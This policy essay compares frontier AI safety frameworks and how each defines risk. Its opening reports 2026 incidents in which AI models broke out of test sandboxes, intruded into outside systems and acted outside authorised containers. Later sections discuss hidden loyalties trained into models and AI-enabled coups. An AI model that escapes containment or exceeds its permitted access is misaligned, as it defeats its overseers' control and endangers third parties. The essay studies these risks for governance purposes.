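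Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as well as its cybersecurity tests. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the action runs. It also asked outside testers to keep tests offline by default, confirm that each task can be solved, and tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording remains a clear instruction even if the network is misconfigured.

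AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over internet access. Its testers will have to justify internet access each time. When they design a test, they will assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

Anthropic's August Risk Report, published on the 14th, raised the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. (The rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons also worsened, for an unrelated reason. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts this down to an eleven-month gap in the company's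 filters.)

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report's threat models concern catastrophic risks. The break-ins didn't fit those threat models but mattered as evidence of how a model might behave somewhere more dangerous, so the higher rating doesn't mean that Anthropic regarded them as catastrophes. Anthropic raised the rating while its published explanation was still mainly operational, and only in September called the behaviour more serious than anything of the kind in its earlier system cards. The next Risk Report should show whether Anthropic kept the rating at "low" after that finding.

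### Did the frameworks miss the problem or reveal it?

The frameworks may have focused on the wrong stage of development. Most of them attach the strongest safeguards to release, which makes testing look like harmless measurement. But developers also want to know what a model could do without its safeguards, so they test the models that are best at hacking with the fewest restrictions. This was safe only as long as the sandbox contained the models. OpenAI later found that its production setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

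The incidents can also be read as evidence that the system worked. Frameworks are a large part of why companies run these tests, and the tests showed how the models could behave before millions of people were using them as agents. The frameworks also gave the companies a process for responding to the results. OpenAI planned to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic adjusted a published rating within about two weeks. In an April risk update written under its policy, Anthropic had already admitted to errors in monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models.

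The second reading is right about the response but weaker on how the incidents were discovered. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion into its systems. General security monitoring alerted both OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic began searching only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incident. None of them learned of the problem from a test result. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not warn of misalignment this severe, and its earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

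The incidents may not reflect how models behave outside testing. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour there, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But companies also use powerful models internally, and outsiders know little about that use. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained on 2 September that Anthropic hadn't told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. A week later, Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and non-cyber tests, had found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed.

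## What the documents share and what they leave out

Most of the documents fitted the incidents of summer 2026 poorly, largely because they are based on the expectation that a dangerous ability will appear in a test and cause harm only after release. That expectation rests on premises that nearly all the documents share but none of them lists, so the list below is inferred from their requirements.

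### Five shared premises

1. Severe harm comes about through what a model can do.
2. A developer can measure those abilities before the harm happens.
3. The harm arrives as an event that people can identify.
4. The developer is the party best placed to prevent it.
5. Development continues unless a threshold stops it.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied harm tightly to the model by limiting its commitments to large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. OpenAI similarly bases its Preparedness Framework on the belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. Cohere and the two Chinese frameworks depart from this focus on capabilities by giving weight to the setting in which a model is used, and xAI does so by testing a model's tendencies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,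 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to how access and configuration change the risk.

Several documents also say that tests may not come in time. Anthropic now writes that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong safety arguments instead. One of Google DeepMind's levels for automated research applies to a model that has already "been used to accelerate AI development", which the company can confirm only once the acceleration has begun. Meta treats losing the ability to evaluate a model as a catastrophic outcome in itself.

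SB 53 depends most on harm being an event, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the revised FRONTIER Act's category of recursive self-improvement both concern processes instead. The EU's Code and TC260's framework can cover harms that develop slowly, and Meta adds up the losses from many small frauds.

In the company frameworks, the developer judges its own safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that such a framework settles who may make the decision and on what evidence, rather than making the decision itself. In Europe, the AI Office can question the developer's judgment. Zhang and colleagues propose making the developer one participant among several in China's emergency system. Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but its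 June policy proposal for legislators (Anthropic, 2026) calls for frontier developers to answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results.

Google DeepMind states the last premise most plainly. A model that reaches none of the company's capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release. A model that is dangerous in a way the levels don't cover would therefore pass. Anthropic departs from this in part by requiring its Risk Reports to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The proposed MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release. None of the company frameworks requires a developer to show that its next model is worth building before starting work on it.

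### How a harm comes to be missing

A harm can be missing from a framework because the same organisation covers it in another policy, because a stated criterion excludes it, or because the framework never raises it. In the first case, a reader can assess how strong the other policy is, and in the second, whether the criterion is a good one. In the third, there is no wording to examine, and only a comparison with other documents can show that the omission matters.

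Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer other concerns to wider company policies, and Britain's technology department did the same with bias when it renamed its AI institute. Meta states a criterion that excludes some gradual harms, and SB 53 excludes falls in the value of shares. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks omit some subjects entirely, such as the people who label training data or review disturbing content for AI companies. This omission alone proves little, since employment law is the more obvious way to protect those workers.

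Some omissions are of more than one kind. OpenAI removed persuasion under its five criteria and also moved it to other policies. Anthropic's table of threat models has no row for cyberattacks, and the company doesn't explain why in the policy. But in its June proposal, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk that the law should require developers to test for. The company evidently thinks cyberattacks can be catastrophic, so the table must omit them for some other reason.

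Other definitions of the problem make the most important omissions easier to see. Each definition below rejects at least one of the five premises.

### Gradual loss and accumulating harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI model disobeying anyone. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, that need shrinks. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to fear a general strike. Losses of influence also reinforce one another, because a company that no longer needs workers can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit it. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible, but together these decisions could leave people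 too weak to reverse them.

On this account, the threat comes from competition, which puts any company or country at a disadvantage if it keeps people in work that AI does better. It requires no attacker and no misaligned model in the usual sense. A single developer can hardly be responsible for preventing it, because if that developer withdrew its model, its customers would buy another. Governments would have to act, probably together.

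The company frameworks barely cover gradual disempowerment. xAI's December framework discussed two major categories of AI risk, malicious use and loss of control, but gradual disempowerment can happen without a malicious user or a model that evades its developer. Google DeepMind's framework refers several times to "structural risks" that automated research could heighten. These might include the gradual loss of human influence, but the framework's glossary doesn't define the term. Meta describes a closer scenario, in which people lose the skill to override AI systems, but this is only one of the ways people could lose influence.

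The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will lose power once they are no longer economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs almost nobody's work. That is true, but it also means there is little direct evidence for their view.

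The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is concerned with smaller harms that add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

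A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a city's hospitals stop functioning only if three independent defences fail in the same week, and each has a 10% chance of failing that week. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If years of fraud, hacking and public distrust raise each defence's chance of failure to 40%, the combined chance rises to 0.4³, or 64 in 1,000. The hospitals are then 64 times as likely to stop functioning, although none of the smaller harms came near anyone's definition of a catastrophe.

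Kasirzadeh's threat model is therefore a combination of harms that cause the damage by interacting. A developer that looks only at its own models can't see most of this. Responsibility would have to fall to someone who can see across companies and sectors, such as a national regulator that collects reports of small incidents as well as large ones. It would be hard to decide what to leave out, since almost any harm weakens society a little. If any contribution to social fragility were grounds for halting a release, every release would qualify, and the framework would probably end up halting none of them.

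### Seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that the people in charge of AI could use it to seize power. Until now, seizing a country has required help from many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. A head of state might replace officials with systems that obey no one else. A company's leaders might train a hidden loyalty into models that the armed forces later buy, or keep the most capable models for themselves.

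The attacker in this threat model may be authorized to use the system, and the risk arises because a few people control it. The leaders of a company or government can't be solely responsible for managing that risk, because they may be the attackers. Boards, courts, legislatures and outside auditors would need enough power to check them.

Google DeepMind relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by insiders. These may work on ordinary employees, but the people who decide who gets access can presumably give it to themselves. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical capabilities must be robust to malicious actors both inside and outside the company, but it leaves the final decision to its leadership.

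Anthropic comes closest to this definition of the problem. Its recommendations for the industry cover misuse by a company's chief executive, and include making a strong argument that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model. Anthropic itself plans to search development logs for training data that conflicts with the published constitution for its Claude models, which could reveal a hidden loyalty. But while its reporting procedure requires that a board member receive any employee report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, it oddly has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. The board does get quarterly updates on all reports of noncompliance.

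A company that sets a threshold for models able to replace its entire research staff can't easily dismiss the idea that models might replace officials too, even if there is room to doubt that AI could soon replace an army or a civil service.

### Harms in the present and in use

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a joint statement that the letter drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from present ones. They cited worker exploitation, the use of people's data without permission, and synthetic media that spread existing prejudices. They attributed these harms to how companies build and deploy automated systems.

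Their definition treats the company itself as a source of risk, through its ordinary conduct as an employer or seller. The harm comes from its business practices, which a less capable model would not necessarily change. Addressing this harm would require regulators to hold the company accountable and the people affected to have a say in which systems it builds.

Capability thresholds deal badly with harms such as discrimination, since even a weak model can discriminate. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. They cite one proposal for thresholds on discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but also work that finds serious difficulties in expressing such harms in the terms of risk management. It is unclear, for instance, how many unfair rejections would equal one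 death.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also have no category for a government that lawfully buys a model for its armed forces. They concern weapons that users might build or attacks they might carry out. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military AI as an emerging risk of harm in the present.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also look at how people use AI, but for a different reason. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread because organisations had to learn how to use them. They also argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider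 can see if an account sends that email to 50,000 strangers.

On this view, the threat is an accident or a crime in a specific application, caused by careless deployment or weak surrounding defences. Responsibility falls mostly on the organisations that deploy AI, the regulators of each sector and the people who defend ordinary systems. The developer still has duties but is no longer the main line of defence.

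Events in 2026 count against this position. Models broke into Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them commercially, and OpenAI's Astra found unknown software flaws faster than most organisations can install updates. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that testing a model is also a way of using it, and that the break-in resulted from familiar engineering failures, namely poor monitoring and an insecure sandbox. That reasonably explains the break-in, but it gives less support to their expectation that society will have decades to adapt.

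A framework could not adopt all five definitions, because some of them conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep control of AI as it spreads, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that its spread will weaken those institutions.

### The case for a narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defends covering only a few risks. It argues that frameworks are most useful for risks that a frontier model increases beyond what existing tools allow, that are severe and large in scale, that have a credible path to extreme harm, and that could be sudden or irreversible. Such risks may give no adequate warning, so developers need to prepare for them and perhaps stop. The Forum adds that many developers have broader policies for other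 risks.

The argument about warning is strong, as it was for OpenAI's similar criteria. Stopping a release is also expensive, so it makes sense to reserve that power for the worst dangers. If the staff who test for biological weapons also had to check for minor errors such as spelling mistakes, they would have less time for the serious risks.

The Forum's other arguments are weaker. It suggests that countries generally acknowledge extreme risks, while views of other AI risks may depend on culture. But the EU's Code and China's binding rules both address discrimination, and the 28 countries at Bletchley called fairness and bias critically important. Governments might disagree about particular cases, but they also disagree about how urgent loss of control is.

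The Forum also cites official definitions of catastrophe as precedents. Britain's National Risk Register uses the word for an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The definition from FEMA, the American disaster agency, includes extraordinary disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions". An AI persuasion campaign that paralysed a government without killing anyone might be a catastrophe under FEMA's definition, though probably not under OpenAI's.

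The Frontier Model Forum recommends using its four features to decide whether a newly discovered risk belongs in a framework. If monitoring detected a new harm that was slow or reversible, those traits would count against including it.

To test the claim that broader policies cover the omitted harms, one can check which policy applies to each harm and what duties it imposes. The entries in this table are inferred from the frameworks, including the information they contain about those other policies.

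| Omitted harm | Where the company deals with it | Who has the main duty | Rule that could delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ban on campaigning, Model Spec, investigations of misuse | Users, with OpenAI as enforcer | None described |
| Concerns outside Anthropic's four threat models | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts | Users, with Anthropic as enforcer and researcher | None described |
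| Risks outside Google DeepMind's framework | Google's wider responsibility practices | Google | Not specified, though these practices may require stricter safeguards |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No specific policy named | Nobody | None |

The Forum is therefore right that other policies exist for many of the omitted harms. These policies work best when a user breaks a rule, because the company can then close the account. They are less effective against harms that arise from permitted use. For example, the political views of ten million people could gradually converge as they each use a chatbot as intended, without anyone violating a usage policy.

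Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports on its chosen threats and to commission an annual outside check that it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy attaches no similar duties to the company's research on societal impacts. Identical duties for societal harms would often be excessive, since a slow harm may leave time for correction after release. But someone should at least be required to look for these harms, publish what they find and respond to it.

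Even the framework that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, which does cover manipulation, has no tiers for it yet.

### Who has no part

The public mostly appears in these documents as possible victims and as readers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks the people at risk how much risk they would accept. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and gives outsiders a redacted version. Under OpenAI's legal framework, users can report an incident through a form, so they have a role after something has gone wrong.

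Other industries have broader practices. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard on well-being that uses self-driving cars as an example and lists pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates among those whose interests a developer should consider. They also report that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. People can argue about these figures without knowing how a reactor works. None of the frontier documents sets a comparable probability limit that the public could dispute.

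How much danger to tolerate in return for AI's benefits is a separate question from the details of a biological weapons test, which a company could fairly refuse to discuss in public meetings. The Frontier Model Forum says the question of tolerable danger needs "inclusive public discourse", but it doesn't propose a way for the public to influence a developer's decision.

Businesses that build products on a model also have a small role in the documents, except in Cohere's framework, TC260's and, to some extent, the EU's rules. Suppose a hospital connects a general-purpose model to its patient records and lets it reorder the waiting list. The developer tested the model without those records, and the hospital may never have seen the test results. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them, which creates blind spots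 where one company's system connects to another's.

Countries without a frontier developer have the least influence. Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good", but its framework gives other countries no say in how much of it to provide. In Seoul, the companies promised to consider input from their home governments where appropriate. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the US government "and its partners" among the bodies whose feedback OpenAI may use. Its May 2026 framework adds the European Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine the company. A country with a small market has no comparable way to get onto the list, even if its hospitals and banks rely on the same models.

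## How each definition decides which safeguards look adequate

Suppose a developer's filter blocks 95% of the questions that would help someone make a biological weapon. (All figures about this filter are invented.) Whether the filter is adequate depends on which harm it should prevent, how much of that harm is tolerable, what the result is compared with, and whose evidence counts. A framework's definition of the problem sets these four criteria, often implicitly, and changing one of them can reverse the verdict on the same filter.

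### Which harm, and how much of it

A filter that refuses dangerous requests works well against a novice who gives up after a refusal. It does nothing against spies who copy the model's weights, since they can run the model without the filter, or against a model that sabotages its developer's research. Even for misuse, whether the filter is adequate depends on the attacker's skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that companies' thresholds often don't make clear whether they apply to a novice or an expert. An expert might split one dangerous question into ten that look harmless, and a test built on novices' questions would miss this.

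The amount of harm is just as easy to misjudge. If a user rephrases a blocked question 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the user has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 14% until the user opens another account.

Suppose that the filter and the account bans together cut the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1% to 0.1%. Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. American aviation sets a limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about one in 114,155 years of operation. British nuclear power has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the remaining risk of an epidemic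 would be ten times that. The nuclear limit is for a risk of death, so a limit for an epidemic would presumably be stricter.

Measurable standards for filters, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no developer that specified one, although Meta's framework now gives some illustrative figures.

Whoever chooses the figure that defines a catastrophe can influence which safeguards are required. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines Anthropic's first policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The paper finds no rigorous justification for these numbers and warns that a developer could argue for a higher death threshold to escape stricter rules. Anthropic has since dropped the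 figures.

### Compared with what

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that a developer might use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The 5% of questions that get past the filter give attackers new help compared with the tools of 2021, but none compared with a rival's unfiltered model. Against the rival's model, even a filter that blocked only half the questions would look more than adequate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

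Other industries also compare risks. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This sets the standard at good current practice rather than at the practice of the least careful competitor. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

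The choice matters most when there are several developers. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (these figures are invented too). The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore about one percentage point, nearly the same as its absolute risk, so the risk from its rivals does not justify weaker safeguards.

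Now suppose the whole 4.9% comes from would-be attackers who will use whichever model they can get. If one developer withdraws, the attackers switch to another model and the total stays at 4.9%. Each of the five can truthfully say its marginal risk is zero, because marginal risk covers only what one developer could change alone. Yet if all five withdrew together, the total would fall to zero. A framework based only on marginal risk will therefore excuse every developer while the total stays at 4.9%.

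Attackers probably wouldn't switch models so smoothly. According to Williams and colleagues, total misuse stays the same only if attackers know which model is riskiest, can switch models easily and gain nothing from using two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because two models may have complementary strengths. The argument also fails for accidents. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a company that relaxes its own safeguards exposes its own users too. Loss of control involves no attacker who could switch models, and two models that each carry a 1% risk together carry nearly 2%.

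A small marginal risk can even be a sign that the total risk is very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share could be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first developer to build such a system determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction and added that the risks are also correlated, because developers use similar technology. If that technology has a hidden flaw, removing one developer changes little.

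### When one developer holds back

The best reply to all this is that a developer controls only its own decisions. If holding back achieves little, the public gains little from the sacrifice, and it could end up less safe if careless rivals take over the market, as Anthropic argues. Starting from the invented total of 4.9%, the result depends on what everyone else does:

| After one developer withdraws | Total yearly risk |
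|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 3.9% |
| One rival follows its example | 3.0% |
| All the risk comes from attackers, who switch models | 4.9% |
| The other four become less careful, at 1.3% each | 5.1% |

Withdrawing increases the total risk if the risk from each of the other four rises above about 1.25%. That is not a large increase, so Anthropic's worry is reasonable. But if just one of the four also withdraws, the total falls to 3%, and there is little evidence about which response is more likely.

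Developers also react to what they expect of one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer would then be relaxing its filter because of systems that don't exist yet.

### On whose evidence

The filter's 95% depends on the questions used to test it. If the developer's own staff wrote them, an outside team with different tricks might get a much lower figure. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends heavily on the testers' skill and can't cover every possible input. A developer that finds no way past its filter therefore can't be sure that none exists.

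Whether a safeguard looks adequate therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must show that the filter is unsafe, it counts as adequate until somebody breaks it. For the most capable models, Kasirzadeh suggests considering the precautionary principle, under which the developer would have to show that going ahead is not harmful. Test results that are adequate under the first rule could be inadequate under the second.

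In the documents that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined, developers kept most of the control over evidence. No developer scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet how it tests capabilities, and all twelve scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU's Code and Anthropic's external reviews now give outsiders a larger role.

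### Outside assessments

That study, by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed scoring of the frameworks so far. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

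Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some of the lowest results were in these areas:

- **Unknown risks:** nine of the twelve developers scored zero for committing to look for kinds of danger outside their existing lists, and the rest scored at most 10%.
- **Tolerable risk:** every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none stated a limit that combined probability with severity.
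- **Loss of control:** the median score for safeguards was 6%, because developers mostly described research they hoped to do.

The researchers acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that other people might score the same passage differently. They also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

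Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced the framework versions that SaferAI scored. OpenAI's is still in force and Cohere's apparently is too, so the scores are better evidence about those two frameworks than about the others.

The Oxford study, by Ziosi and colleagues, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management, including one for medical devices, but didn't score them. The standards mostly describe how to search for risks, whereas the frameworks tend to start from a fixed list. The frameworks also rarely explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a company's threshold for biological weapons and its threshold for automated research represent the same level of risk.

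The comparison also found that the general standards contain little or nothing about incident reporting, stress tests by outsiders, or early signs that should trigger deeper testing, all of which some frameworks cover. The standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and the international body ISO reviews its standards only every five years. An AI developer that followed the standards exactly would still lack some of the safeguards it most needs.

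These two assessments agree closely, but they aren't independent. SaferAI staff contributed to the Oxford comparison, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal from which SaferAI derived its criteria.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which Google DeepMind's framework also uses. Safety engineers develop a safety case from the start of a system's design until the system is retired, but the paper found that frontier AI researchers mostly apply the method to a finished model, just before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

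On this view, the filter is a late addition, and a proper safety case would also cover whether the developer could have kept dangerous biology out of the training data and who will watch for new jailbreaks after release. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the developer would also have to raise the filter's success rate from 95% to 99% if doing so would cost little, even if 95% met the developer's own threshold and beat every competitor's rate.

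The paper is weaker evidence about the frameworks themselves, since it mainly criticises research that influenced them, and its sample safety case is only an illustration. But the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing, support its main point.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues, giving only their own views in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further than the other critics. They want a developer to estimate not only the risk from unforeseen dangers but also the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail to contain one. They say the developer should then state the total remaining risk and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits.

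One of their examples is an inconsistency in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat model outside its tests posed substantial risk. It left highly persuasive AI out of that commitment because nobody understood it well enough, even though poor understanding is a reason to widen an estimate of risk.

All five documents that Collman and colleagues reviewed have since changed, and some of their criticisms are out of date. They objected that Google DeepMind treated automated AI research as a kind of misuse, when the greater danger was that the lab itself would build something nobody could control. Google DeepMind now groups automated research with misalignment. Anthropic's Risk Reports now give an overall level of risk and weigh it against benefits, though they describe the level in words such as "low" rather than as a probability. OpenAI has moved in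 the opposite direction on one point. Its 2023 framework promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, which Collman and colleagues welcomed but thought insufficient. SaferAI's researchers say OpenAI's later framework lacks this promise.

One weakness of the demand for numbers is that nobody has good data on the chance of losing control of an AI system, so a figure such as 2.3% would look far more exact than it was. In their later paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who compare different kinds of risk. Collman and colleagues would reply that even a rough number lets people see where they disagree. A wide range, such as "between 0.1% and 10%", would probably address both concerns, since it would show how little the developer knows and still give the public an estimate to dispute.

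They also expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless, because they think building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. A reader can accept their criticism of the documents without sharing that forecast.

### What a risk-management rubric can't see

WPR also applies to these assessments. SaferAI's rubric gives higher scores for written risk limits, risk officers, audits and precise thresholds. These criteria imply that the problem is poor risk management, because developers lack procedures that airlines and nuclear operators have. The developer again has the main responsibility, and the remedy is better procedures. The rubric rests on the assumption that good management can make building frontier AI acceptable.

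This affects which companies score well. Cohere came last, partly because its framework is vague on many points, although the same researchers found that it had the clearest process for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. But the rubric's four suggested areas of risk are weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, so Cohere's coverage of discrimination would presumably earn little credit there.

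The rubric also measures whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, as the researchers say. A developer that clearly announced a reckless limit could outscore one that was vague about a cautious limit. Because the rubric scores each company separately, five developers could all get full marks while each posed a 1% yearly risk, for a combined yearly risk of 4.9%.

The analogy with aviation is also incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Under a rubric that asks each AI developer to write its own limit, there is no such regulator to make the limit binding.

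The rubric gives credit for some measures beyond routine management: halting development when safeguards fall short, seeking outside or public guidance on tolerable risk, and protecting whistleblowers. But it treats a halt as one company's response to its own failed safeguards. Other definitions of the problem allow for different safeguards.

If the cause is competition between developers, the natural safeguard is a pause that binds all of them, including those whose filters work. A pause would address the problem of attackers switching models, because they would have no other model to switch to. It would also delay the benefits of AI and require some way of detecting developers who break it.

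If the danger is that a few people could use AI to seize power, the filter might make it slightly worse, because customers would get the restricted model while the company's leaders kept the full one. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive could do little to stop the chief executive from misusing that model. Adequate safeguards would have to limit what any one person or company could control, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve access to the most capable models.

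Liability becomes important if the problem is that developers impose costs on other people without paying for them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. If they treated AI developers the same way, a developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that the attackers would have used another model. A company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguard to match a rival would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. However, liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

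Public consent matters most if the wrong is exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. Unlike an airline passenger, a person who catches an engineered virus never chose to take the risk. On this view, even a filter that blocked 99.9% of weapons questions would be inadequate until the public, or a government acting for it, had accepted the remaining risk. Deciding which public must consent is hard, because requiring every country to agree would give each one a veto, while a vote in the developer's home country would leave out most of the people at risk.
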